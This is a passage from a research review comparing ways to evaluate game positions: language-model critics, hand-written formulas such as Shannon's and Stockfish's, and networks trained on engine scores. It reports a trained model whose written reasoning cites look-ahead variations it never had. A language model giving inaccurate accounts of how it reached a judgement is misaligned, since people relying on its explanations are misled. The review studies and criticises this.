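Here s is the current position, from which the program has played K short variations. V(s₁) is the written assessment of the position at the end of the first variation, and d₁ describes the moves that led there. G₂ combines the two, and G₁ merges the results for all K variations into one text. If the values were numbers, G₂ would be addition and G₁ would be an average, so this is a form of backup in which a language model replaces the arithmetic.

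For 5×5 Breakthrough, a strong Monte Carlo tree search played up to four variations of four plies from each position. Llama-3.1-8B assessed the final positions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B merged the assessments. The merged text covered tactics, pawn structure, piece activity and suggested moves, and ended by naming the side with the advantage. Llama-3.1-8B was then trained on these texts to write a similar assessment from the board alone.

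After training, the small model correctly identified which side was ahead in more than 85 per cent of positions, compared with 61 per cent for the best untrained model. The test used 3,000 positions and determined the correct answers from simulated games. It labelled a side as ahead only if its win rate passed a threshold, which probably excluded the closest positions. It also left out answers that a program could not parse. The readable critic was accurate in this test, but only after the training that a critic is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment also needed a good Breakthrough player to supply the variations.

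Feng and colleagues did not use the Breakthrough assessments to guide a game search. The only verdicts were "white" and "black", so most leaves would have tied. In noughts and crosses, they did use written assessments to choose moves. One model assessed the candidate moves, and another read the assessments and picked a move. The win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9 over training, though the opponent moved at random. The assessing model tended to make up claims about moves that were not in its training data, so the team restricted the choice to moves that the playing model already favoured.

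A simpler experiment had GPT-4o-mini navigate two mazes without any training. When the model chose moves by its own written assessments, its average reward was −18.3 in one maze and −33.6 in the other, where a higher number means a shorter route. Its assessments were much better when it first looked three steps ahead along eight random variations and summarised the results, which raised the averages to −11.2 and −12.2.

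The reason a model gives for a score may not be what produced the score. In one of the paper's sample positions, White is to move with pawns on a1, b1, e1, b2 and b3, and Black has pawns on b4, c4, c5 and e5. The untrained model favoured Black. The trained model correctly favoured White, whose pawn on b3 can capture on c4 and then reach the last row before Black can stop it. But the trained model's text recommends the capture "given the look-ahead variations", although the model worked from the board alone and had no such variations. It presumably picked up the phrase from its training texts, which the larger model wrote with variations available.

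Those training texts also have faults. In a sample assessment that favors White, the larger model's first suggestion is to push a pawn from d3 to d4. The move is illegal because a black pawn stands on d4 and pawns in Breakthrough capture only diagonally. The accuracy test would not detect this error, since it checked only which side the assessment favored.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* looks for this kind of gap more directly by comparing a model's stated beliefs about hidden facts in a game with what a probe, a small program trained on the model's internal activity, can recover about them. It finds what its subtitle calls "broken links" between observations, beliefs and actions. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on the reasons a critic gives for a score.

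The reasons a language-model critic gives are useful for catching mistakes. A player who spots a mistake in them, such as advice to push the pawn to d4, will know to distrust the rest. To find out whether pawn structure affected the critic's score, however, one has to change the pawns, ask for a new score and compare the two. With a hand-written formula, one can read the pawn-structure term directly.

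### Better models, better critics

A language-model critic can improve whenever a better model comes out, with no change to the search around it, whereas a formula stays the same until someone rewrites it. Language models have been improving quickly. PokéChamp offers some support for this argument. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o raised its win rate against Abyssal by 28 points with custom teams, and by 4 to 7 points in the other three settings. If each figure comes from about 25 games, only the 28-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. Even that gain may not be due to the critic, because GPT-4o replaced Llama in all three of the language model's roles.

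A language model's knowledge can also go out of date. In March 2025, Karten and colleagues tested a faster version of PokéChamp on the public website, this time using the model to choose on each turn between searching and relying on the damage calculator. Its rating moved between 1150 and 1310, below the earlier result. They attribute the drop to changes in players' teams and tactics. The program supplied current statistics, but the model's older knowledge seemed to outweigh them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the search had also changed. A model trained later would be up to date only until the tactics changed again.

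Progress on other tasks may not carry over to judging positions. In the paper on the 2025 contest, Karten and colleagues compared the Pokémon results of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The highest rank correlation between a benchmark and the Pokémon results was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order of models. The average, ignoring sign, was 0.45. Some models with leading scores elsewhere did badly in battles, and some weaker ones did well. These results are for whole agents from early 2026 or before, including their search and prompts, so they don't show how well each model evaluates a position.

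A new model can also use the scoring scale differently, and then someone has to reset the critic's weight relative to the piece count.

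## The case for rule-based evaluators

A hand-written formula gives a position the same score every time until someone edits it, and it takes only about a millionth of a second. A search can therefore score millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write one answer. The formula is crude, but its speed lets the program look further ahead, where many of the factors the formula ignores lead to captures, which it does count.

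### Shannon's formula applied to one position

Written out in full, the evaluator that Shannon proposed in 1950 is

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP + 0.1ΔM − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI).

Here Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D is the number of doubled pawns (two on one file), S the number of backward pawns (behind their neighbours and unable to advance safely) and I the number of isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else.

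Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. He listed further terms in an appendix, including passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own or a neighbouring file, and attacks on the squares around the king. He left out forks and discovered checks because a search finds them by trying the moves. The formula is meant for advantages that last longer than the lines the program examines.

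Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, published a position together with a breakdown of its score by Stockfish's own hand-written formula, which allows a comparison with Shannon's. White has a king on h1, queen on d8, rooks on b1 and g2, bishops on e2 and e3, a knight on b6 and pawns on a5, d5, e4, f3 and g5. Black has a king on g8, queen on g6, rooks on b7 and h5, bishops on e8 and g7, a knight on d6 and pawns on a6, b5, e5, e7, f7 and h4. It is Black's turn. Shannon's formula gives:

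| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material, without kings | 33 | 34 | −1.0 |
| Weak pawns | 2 (a5 isolated, f3 backward) | 3 (e-pawns doubled, a6 backward, h4 isolated) | +0.5 |
| Legal moves, if it were that side's turn | 43 | 32 | +1.1 |
| Total | | | +0.6 |

Black is a pawn ahead, but White's pieces have more freedom. Black's bishop on e8, for instance, has no legal move, because it shields the king from White's queen. Black's knight and queen both attack the pawn on e4, which only one pawn defends, so the position fails Shannon's test for being quiet, and a full program would search a little further before scoring it.

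Stockfish's formula scored the same position at −1.00, and the breakdown shows where it differs from Shannon's. The middlegame figures for material (−0.73) and mobility (+0.83) are close, but Stockfish also deducts 0.79 for Black's passed pawns on b5 and h4, 0.46 for threats and 0.27 for king safety. A programmer who thought 0.79 was too much for those two pawns could lower that weight, leave the rest alone and play a few thousand test games to see whether the program improved. Shannon expected such changes to affect style as well as strength, with high weights on positional weaknesses producing a positional player.

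Every term in Shannon's formula is a difference between the two sides, so swapping their colours and turning the board round to match changes a score of +0.6 to exactly −0.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to test language models, though complete engines can violate it too, especially in shallow searches. An evaluator without this symmetry might score an attack as winning when White has it but only promising when Black does.

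Repeatability is useful in a search because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Programs store the results for positions they have already searched in what Plaat calls a transposition table, and reuse them. With a formula, recalculating the score would give the same result as the stored one. A program can also store a language model's score, but if the model's answers vary, the search will keep reusing a single sample that may be unusually high or low.

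### From centipawns to winning chances

A score of +0.6 doesn't say how often White would win. Lichess, a free chess website, converts Stockfish's centipawn scores (cp) with the formula

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · cp)) − 1),

using games between players rated 2300 as its benchmark. This works out at 59.1 per cent for +100 and 75.1 per cent for +300. A level position gets 50 per cent even though some level games end in draws, so the figure makes most sense as an expected score, with a draw counted as half a win.

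The curve flattens as the advantage grows. A drop from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers a player's winning chances by 25 percentage points, while a drop from +900 to +600 lowers them by about 6. Lichess prefers percentages because losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal game but nearly irrelevant in one that is already won.

Stockfish uses a different scale. In version 15.1, Stockfish's developers untied a score of +1.00 from the value of a pawn and defined it as a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, refitted the scale to two million games that Stockfish had played against itself. For a score of s pawns, with a reference amount of material on the board, the fitted model is approximately

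P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(s − 1))).

The chance of losing is the same expression with −s in place of s, and draws make up the rest.

| Centipawn score | Lichess, expected score | Stockfish, wins | Stockfish, draws | Stockfish, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% |
| +100 | 59.1% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| +300 | 75.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost 100% |

The scales differ mainly because the players differ in strength. People rated 2300 often fail to win with an advantage of +300, while Stockfish almost never fails when playing against itself. Neither scale is the value function, which assumes perfect play and therefore gives each position a definite result, not a probability such as 59 per cent.

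Even Stockfish's own centipawn scale has changed between versions. After Nurnberg's update, a position that used to show +78 shows about +100, although the engine plays exactly as before. An average error of 100 centipawns measured against one version is therefore not quite equivalent to the same figure measured against another.

The choice of curve doesn't affect which move minimax picks, because any rising curve keeps the leaves in the same order. Monte Carlo tree search averages its scores, so the curve's shape can affect its choice. Lanctot and colleagues passed their formulas' scores through a similar S-shaped curve, which stops one very large material lead from dominating an average. Guo and colleagues instead just divided their piece count by 1,000.

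### What one language-model call costs

Shannon considered one microsecond per position "very optimistic" for a computer of 1950. The network in Stockfish now takes less than that. The machine that tested Nurnberg's change ran Stockfish at about 574,000 positions a second, including generating moves and managing the search. A program that evaluates positions only by counting pieces should be faster still, because counting takes less arithmetic than running the network.

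In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to play the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model took 3 to 6 seconds to reason about a position and choose one move. The chess machine above gets through 1.7 million positions in 3 seconds.

That is about enough for an eight-ply alpha-beta search, which has 1.6 million leaves in the best case. A critic that took 3 seconds per leaf, scoring them one at a time, would need 56 days. Even a two-ply search with perfect pruning has 59 leaves, which would take the critic three minutes.

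This comparison understates how fast a critic could be, since the 3 to 6 seconds include written reasoning. A model that answered with a single token, on hardware that handled many positions at once, would be much faster. But even at 1,000 positions a second, it would be over 500 times slower than Stockfish running on one ordinary test machine.

To train their model, Yu and colleagues estimated how good each position was by playing on from it many times and averaging the rewards. A single playout of 100 moves would have taken 5 to 10 minutes with the language model choosing the moves, so they used random moves instead and got more than 1,000 playouts of the game 2048 in under 3 seconds.

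Random play is a poor guide to what a good player would achieve from a position, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Training with estimates from random play nevertheless raised the model's average score in 2048 from 3,335 to 4,504, and the average number of boxes it placed per Sokoban level from 0.72 to 0.94. The estimates guided training rather than a search during play, and they came from random playouts rather than a hand-written formula. Still, the result supports the general argument for fast evaluators, which is that rough estimates can be useful if a program can compute a thousand of them.

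### How far depth makes up for a crude formula

Suppose White's knight can fork Black's king and rook. A piece count of the current position shows nothing unusual. Three plies later, the knight has given check, the king has moved and the rook is gone, so the same count gives White five extra points. The search makes up for the formula's lack of tactical knowledge. Programs that search this way rely on what Plaat calls a basic assumption, that looking deeper improves the answer. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time.

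Lanctot and colleagues' experiments with Breakthrough show one limit of the assumption. They used two hand-written formulas, one that mainly counted pieces and how far they had advanced, and another that gave a piece a separate value on each square. When two alpha-beta programs played each other, the one with the simpler formula won 70 per cent of games at one second per move, 53 per cent at five seconds and 31 per cent at ten. The more detailed formula gained from the extra time and overtook the simpler one, whereas the result should have settled near 50 per cent if depth merely evened out differences between evaluators.

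Searching deeper also can't help when an advantage takes longer to matter than the search can follow. To be worth using, a language-model critic would have to judge these slow advantages well enough to make up for the several plies of search lost by calling it. Fluent comments about king safety are not evidence that it can.

### Hand-written formulas in Monte Carlo tree search

Hand-written formulas have also improved Monte Carlo tree search, which can work without them because it can use playouts to evaluate positions. Lanctot and colleagues combined playout results with formula scores backed up by minimax, and this helped in three games.

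In Kalah, players sow stones around a board and collect them in a store. The formula was the number of stones in one player's store minus the number in the other's. Both programs already used it to score playouts stopped after four moves, but the program that also used the minimaxed scores had a clear advantage when it gave them between 10 and 50 per cent of the weight.

In Breakthrough, the gain over plain playouts was even larger when both programs stopped their playouts after 20 moves and applied the formula there, with the program using minimaxed scores winning 87 per cent of games. Lanctot and colleagues also played their strongest simple-formula program against an alpha-beta program using the same formula. At five seconds per move, adding the minimaxed scores raised the simple-formula program's win rate against alpha-beta from 39 to 62 per cent.

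Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group, was a harder test because the program was already a champion. Without its hand-written preferences for certain kinds of move, the program using minimaxed scores won 60 per cent of games at one second per move and 63 per cent at five. With those preferences switched on, it won just 50.6 per cent over 32,000 games, apparently because they already supplied much of what the formula contributed. The method brought no significant improvement in Chinese Checkers or the card game Hearts, and Lanctot and colleagues left open whether better formulas would have changed that.

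Baier and Winands compared three other uses of a formula: choosing moves within a playout, scoring a playout that stops early, and giving a new position a made-up record to start with. In the third, a position that scores 0.6 might begin with 60 wins from 100 imaginary visits. Real results gradually outweigh the imaginary ones, so a bad initial score does less harm the longer the search runs.

The starting record worked best when its score came from a shallow minimax search rather than a single application of the formula. Of the combinations tested, this version was the strongest in Othello, Breakthrough and Catch the Lion, a small relative of Japanese chess. In Breakthrough it also beat a well-tuned minimax program. The program could run one search inside another because the formula took little computation. Doing the same with a language model evaluating the leaves would take a great deal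 of computation.

### What people failed to write down

Shannon warned that chess principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that each one probably has counterexamples. Sobczyk's position may be such a case. Stockfish's hand-written formula put White a pawn behind, but the small neural network Stockfish also used by then scored the position at +1.54 for White. No single term in the breakdown looks absurd. If the network was right, the fault probably lies in how the terms combine, and a programmer could read the whole formula and still struggle to tell which line to change.

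Many games, including Go and Pokémon, have no good formula for evaluating positions. In chess, where people had put the most effort into writing one, a trained network has replaced it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the first version, from 2020, which learned from the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. It made the engine more than 80 points stronger on Elo, the usual chess rating scale, where an 80-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61 per cent. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

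The network achieved this even though it cut the engine's speed roughly in half, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in the forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. Better judgement can evidently be worth more than speed, which favours using a critic. But a language model slows evaluation far more than this network did, by a factor of hundreds or more.

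For a few years Stockfish kept its hand-written formula for positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where a fast, inaccurate score was good enough. Stockfish 16.1 dropped it. The developers called the formula "probably the best of its class" in a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each. Version 16.1 instead used a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions. Stockfish 19 removed that network too, because it did badly in some positions, and now uses only one.

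Stockfish's old formula was still strong. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (carldaman and schahmatist), one user estimated that Stockfish 16 without its network would still rank among the top 14 or 15 engines. But smaller projects have also switched to networks. Ratsu's developer reported a gain of 331 Elo points in self-play after replacing the engine's formula with a network (znx and ranzuh, 2026, *New engine releases & news H1 2026*). Matches between two versions of one program may exaggerate such a gain, but it is four times what Stockfish reported in 2020.

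The strongest rival to a critic in chess is now a trained network that plays better than the best handwritten formula. Most of the computation it needs happens during training, before the game starts. Stockfish 19 uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

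## The case for building the evaluator before play: models trained on engine scores and evaluators written as code

A third approach uses a language model, or a network with the same architecture, to build the evaluator before the game. The search then runs without calling a general language model. Developers can compare the finished evaluator with a reference engine, a strong program used as the standard, or play thousands of test games with it, and discard it if it does badly. Some developers train a network to predict an engine's scores, as Stockfish's developers did with a much smaller network. Others ask a language model to write the evaluator as a program.

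### Learning an engine's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, at 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the score from the position and the move, both written as text. Their largest network had 270 million parameters. It was not trained on prose, so it resembles a language model only in its construction.

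To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap between the program's two ratings: people resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

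The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and memory can't account for that result because only 1.3 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. But the engine whose scores it was trained on solved 99.8 per cent, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. Leela Chess Zero's value network, which learned from self-play, also did better in their tournament when both networks played without search, with a rating of 2418 to 2299.

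A search needs scores for positions, but this network scores moves. Ruoss and colleagues tried both kinds of scoring with a smaller network of 9 million parameters. The version that scored moves solved 83.3 per cent of a set of puzzles, and the version that scored positions solved 77.5 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 move scores but only one position score.

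### Sixty-four classes of winning chances

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger model built on the same principle. It has 2.7 billion parameters and plays chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, which is chess with a shuffled starting position. Its chess training data contained 3.1 billion positions, most of which Stockfish had analysed for one second each, or about a century of computing in total. The model can list all the legal moves with their scores in a single answer, whereas the earlier network had to run once per move.

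Schultz and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawns into winning chances with the Lichess formula and sorted the results into 64 classes, each with its own token. The model therefore predicts a score the way a language model predicts a word. If the classes are equally wide, as they were in the earlier study, each covers about 1.6 percentage points, which is 17 centipawns near equality. In the small example tree, +30 and +40 fall into neighbouring classes because there is a boundary at +34. At +900 a class covers about 125 centipawns, and everything above roughly +1,125 falls into the top class.

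The model gives a probability to every class, which can convey more than a single number can. In one position from the paper, White is a pawn down. For a quiet rook move, the model put nearly all the probability on winning chances of 40 to 45 per cent, but for a bishop sacrifice, Stockfish's choice, it spread the probability over low, medium and high chances. A program can score a move by its most likely class or by the probability-weighted average of the classes. The average gave a higher chess rating, 2923 against 2875, and Wang and colleagues also found that it worked better for marking prose.

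Predicting classes also seems to help training slightly. Ruoss and colleagues compared three versions of their small network, two predicting classes and one predicting a single number. The single-number version solved 80.8 per cent of the puzzles and the version with ordinary classes solved 80.6 per cent. The best version reached 82.0 per cent by spreading each training label over neighbouring classes, which penalised small errors less than large ones. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, had earlier found that this smoothing let a 270-million-parameter network match the puzzle performance of AlphaZero running 400 simulations.

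A mate in three and a mate in five both fall in the top class, as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the program may switch between plans and never finish a won game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent. Schultz and colleagues trained their model to output Stockfish's top move after listing the scores, so it needed no engine during play.

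### Using the trained scores in a tree search

Schultz and colleagues put the model into a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's. Each simulation works as follows.

1. At each stored position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n). Q is the move's average score so far, P is its prior (a share of attention fixed in advance), N and n count visits to the position and to the move, as before, and c is a constant.
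2. On reaching a new position, the program calls the model once. The answer contains the board after the move, the legal replies and a score for each.
3. The highest of those scores becomes the value of the new position, and the program adds it to the totals of the positions above.
4. The same scores set the priors for the next moves. The five best moves share 95 per cent of the prior, with more for the better ones, and all legal moves share the other 5 per cent equally.

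At the setting that worked best, a move rated five percentage points above another gets about 1.65 times the other's share of the 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent keeps every legal move under consideration, so a long enough search can still find a refutation that was missed at first. When Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to prune moves, the search could never find a refutation that GPT-4 left out.

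The table gives the estimated chess ratings and the average time per search.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The total gain is 286 points, which the paper rounds to 300. A player with that advantage would expect to score about 84 per cent. Stockfish at full strength, with two seconds per move, was still well ahead at 3474. Schultz and colleagues warn that their searching programs' ratings are not accurate, because they tied the scale to Stockfish's results in fast games, which a program that takes 12 minutes over a move could not play.

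The 286-point gain came from adding search to the model. The nearest measure of the model's own contribution is a comparison with a plain tree search that used random playouts and equal priors. With 100 simulations each, the program with the model rated 1,435 points higher on the tournament's own scale. Because the model replaced both the playouts and the priors, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better leaf scores.

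With 100 simulations, search also added 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex. Search itself probably contributed somewhat less, because the programs without search used the most likely class while those with search used the average. In chess, that difference accounted for about 50 points.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that needs no search program. It writes a small minimax tree in its answer, with scores at each position, and then outputs a move. Its rating rose as they allowed larger trees.

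### A language model that reads a chess network

None of these models can explain a score in words. Queen, a chess model from Princeton University, is an attempt to combine a trained chess network with a language model that can. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. The connecting layers pass the network's internal activity to SmolLM3 while it writes. The Leela network stayed unchanged while these layers were trained.

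Training began with questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a given file, and went on to questions about positions up to eight moves later. The model then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model from OpenAI. Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. In each round, the model analysed the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the starting position, and the Princeton team trained the chess model on the merged text. This resembles the backup in words that Feng and colleagues used for Breakthrough.

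The team used Stockfish to supply a good move when all three candidates were bad and to reject explanations whose main line was worse than before. They also replaced the numerical score in every merged explanation with Stockfish's. So Queen states its scores in words but learned them from an engine.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, after seven rounds | 2697 |
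| Queen, before the first round | 1782 |
| The same early version without the Leela network | 514 |
| The same early version without the question training | 514 |

Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from the early version, before any of the seven rounds, so the resulting rating of 514 should be compared with that version's 1782. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) instead compares it with 2697 and puts the loss at 2,183 points. Nobody knows how well a version without the network would have played after seven rounds.

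The rating of 514 is also better read as the test's minimum than as a measure of strength. The model lost all 32 of its games, and an unrelated chess model in the same paper has the same rating. Puzzles show the differences between the versions more clearly. The early model's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.7 per cent without the Leela network and 1.3 per cent without the question training. The Leela network was therefore useless until the question training had taught the language model to read it.

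For evaluating positions in a search, Queen offers little advantage over the Leela network it contains. That network is rated 290 points higher and returns its estimate without first writing several paragraphs, as Queen does. The paper's tests cover Queen's moves, predicted lines and prose, but not the accuracy of its scores. The ratings are also rough, because each is based on 32 games against engines and the paper gives no margins of error.

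Queen's weakest point is its explanations, which ought to be its advantage. GPT-5.6-Sol graded several models' explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly. Queen got 2.76, against 3.30 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol, which was grading itself. Bhaskar and colleagues think invented ideas get through the merging step and go back into the training data.

In a further experiment, they replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's examples with templated text that described each move by its effect on the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written formula. The model trained on this text started at 2115 instead of 1782 and was still ahead after three rounds, at 2497 to 2346. Stockfish's neural network chose the moves, so the formula supplied only the vocabulary. For initial training, a good engine's moves described in stock phrases worked better than a leading general model's examples.

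### Evaluators written as code

Training on engine scores requires an engine. A language model can instead write the evaluator as a short program that takes a position and returns a number. The search then runs the program at every leaf without calling the model again.

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two games. In the Game of Pure Strategy, or GOPS, players secretly bid cards from their hands for a series of prize cards, and the higher bid takes each prize. The Resistance: Avalon is a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone debates and votes on whom to send on missions.

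One early evaluator for GOPS, written in Python, is a crude formula in Shannon's style that adds the values of the cards left in a player's hand to the points already won. It gives 17 to a player with 10 points and the cards 2 and 5. This treats the cards as points, although a card wins only the prize it is bid for. Strategist improves such programs by repeating a cycle.

1. The program picks an earlier evaluator and looks through its practice games for positions where the search's estimate differed most from the final result.
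2. It describes these positions in words, and the language model suggests improvements, which go into a queue.
3. The program picks one idea from the queue, using the formula that Monte Carlo tree search uses to pick moves, so that it favours ideas that have worked before but still tries new ones.
4. The language model rewrites the evaluator to include that idea.
5. The new evaluator plays the ten best so far, each with the same amount of search, and its results also count towards the score of the idea.

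Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell which ideas help.

Light and colleagues compared Strategist with simpler ways of getting GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to improve its code. Each method produced 40 evaluators for GOPS. Strategist's evaluators won by an average of 1.5 points per game against the whole field. The best rival with a legible margin was a search that kept revising the few best programs, and its evaluators won by an average of 0.09. The difference was small in Avalon, where Strategist had a win rate of 59 per cent, the same rival 50 per cent and a third method 55 per cent.

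The comparison with trained networks favours Strategist more clearly, but it covers only a small amount of practice. Light and colleagues gave two reinforcement-learning methods the same number of practice games, 320 in GOPS and 160 in Avalon. One method was based on AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, and the other on DeepRole, a program built for Avalon. In Avalon, Strategist won 38 per cent of games to the AlphaGo method's 30, and 44 per cent to the DeepRole method's 33. In GOPS it also finished ahead of both. A few hundred games are very little for a neural network, so the result shows that written code learns faster from a small amount of play, but not which approach would be better after a large amount.

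Light and colleagues compared two ways of improving evaluators, keeping the rest of the improvement cycle the same. One used feedback from games between the evaluators, and the other used a language model's criticism. In GOPS, evaluators improved through games finished 0.87 points ahead of the field on average, while those improved through criticism finished 0.27 behind. This is weak evidence in favour of testing, because results within each group varied by about as much as the two averages differed, or more.

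Ten people also played 30 games of Avalon against the finished system. They won 36.7 per cent and Strategist 33.3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. The written evaluator handled only the moves, and for the discussion a language model filled in a worksheet of questions about the other players before each speech. Building an evaluator beforehand therefore does not remove the language model from play in a game where talking matters.

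### Checking code when nobody knows the right score

A program that encodes a game's rules is easy to check because each move either leads to the right position or doesn't, but there are no reference scores for checking a program that evaluates positions unless a strong engine exists. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write both kinds of program for ten games, four of them newly invented.

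The model wrote code for the rules from a description and five example games. Tests generated from the examples checked every move, and the model corrected its code until it passed or the budget ran out. The model had no similar tests for correcting the evaluators, which the paper calls value functions. It wrote several, and a tournament picked the best one, which was not refined further.

Tree search with the written rules beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. The written evaluators contributed little to this result. Lehrach and colleagues used them in only two games, a larger version of noughts and crosses and a bargaining game, where the evaluator clearly helped the second player. In the other games, adding an evaluator made no noticeable difference compared with random playouts.

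Code may also pass a test despite an error that matters in competent play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. Rules code without the tiebreak agreed perfectly with the sampled random games, but a search using it scored 40.4 per cent against a search using the true rules, where an even match would have given 49.5 per cent.

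If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it appears in none of N games is (1 − r)^N. For r = 0.025, that chance is 88 per cent with five games and 8 per cent with a hundred. The danger is smaller when the written description is complete, because the models in Aguilar Martín's experiments correctly coded the rules they were given but failed to work out a missing rule from examples.

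The experiment was about rules, but evaluators have a similar problem. An evaluator that agrees with Stockfish in nearly all positions from ordinary games may still fail in the unusual positions that a search selects. Aguilar Martín recommends testing evaluators on positions from the search or by using them to play games.

### How strong the written evaluators are

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators by play on a much larger scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast Google model, repeatedly edited C++ evaluators for 50 games. Each new version played inside the same standard tree search, so a better result had to come from the evaluator and its suggested moves. Once the evaluators reliably beat their opponent, the best program so far became the next opponent.

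When used in search, the written evaluators won nearly all of their direct matches against small neural networks trained for the same games. But the networks were weak and lost to the written evaluators even without search. The written evaluators did badly against dedicated engines. Against the engines' easiest settings, they scored 32 to 41 per cent in Othello, at most 10 per cent in Go on a 9×9 board and at most 7 per cent in chess. At higher settings the engines won nearly every game.

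Li and colleagues conclude that search can make good use of the knowledge in an evaluator but can't make up for what is missing. A language model can write terms for material and mobility as quickly as anyone, and automatic testing can tune them, but in chess a new formula starts out much weaker than the hand-written one that Stockfish abandoned.

The trained models have a different weakness. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many games and a reliable engine or solver to score them. Chess has such an engine, but it is stronger and far faster than the model trained on it. Even with up to 16 evaluations running at once, their search took over a third of a second per simulation, while Stockfish searches hundreds of thousands of positions per second. Building the evaluator beforehand makes positions quick to score only if the evaluator is small, like Stockfish's network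 or a page of code.

For a new game with no engine and few records, an evaluator written as code is easier to try than a model trained on engine scores. It needs the rules, a language model for a short time, and enough computing power to run a tournament. If no candidate evaluator beats random playouts, as happened in most of the games Lehrach and colleagues tried, the developer finds out before the first real game and can use the playouts instead.

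## How accurate and consistent are language models' judgements of positions?

A developer can also test a language-model critic before using it by asking it to score positions that a reference engine has already scored. The three views first disagree about how well such a critic would do. It is worth waiting for only if it judges positions well, and supporters of formulas and of purpose-built evaluators doubt that general models do. Since late 2025, several groups have measured how well language models judge chess positions, mostly using models with no extra training for the game.

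### Choosing among five scores

In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested 15 language models on 3,500 chess questions, ranging from the basic rules to picking the best comment on a move. In 500 of them, the model had to estimate Stockfish's score for a position by choosing from five options: −400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 centipawns. Stockfish's score was always within 50 centipawns of one of the options, and the researchers left out positions with a forced mate.

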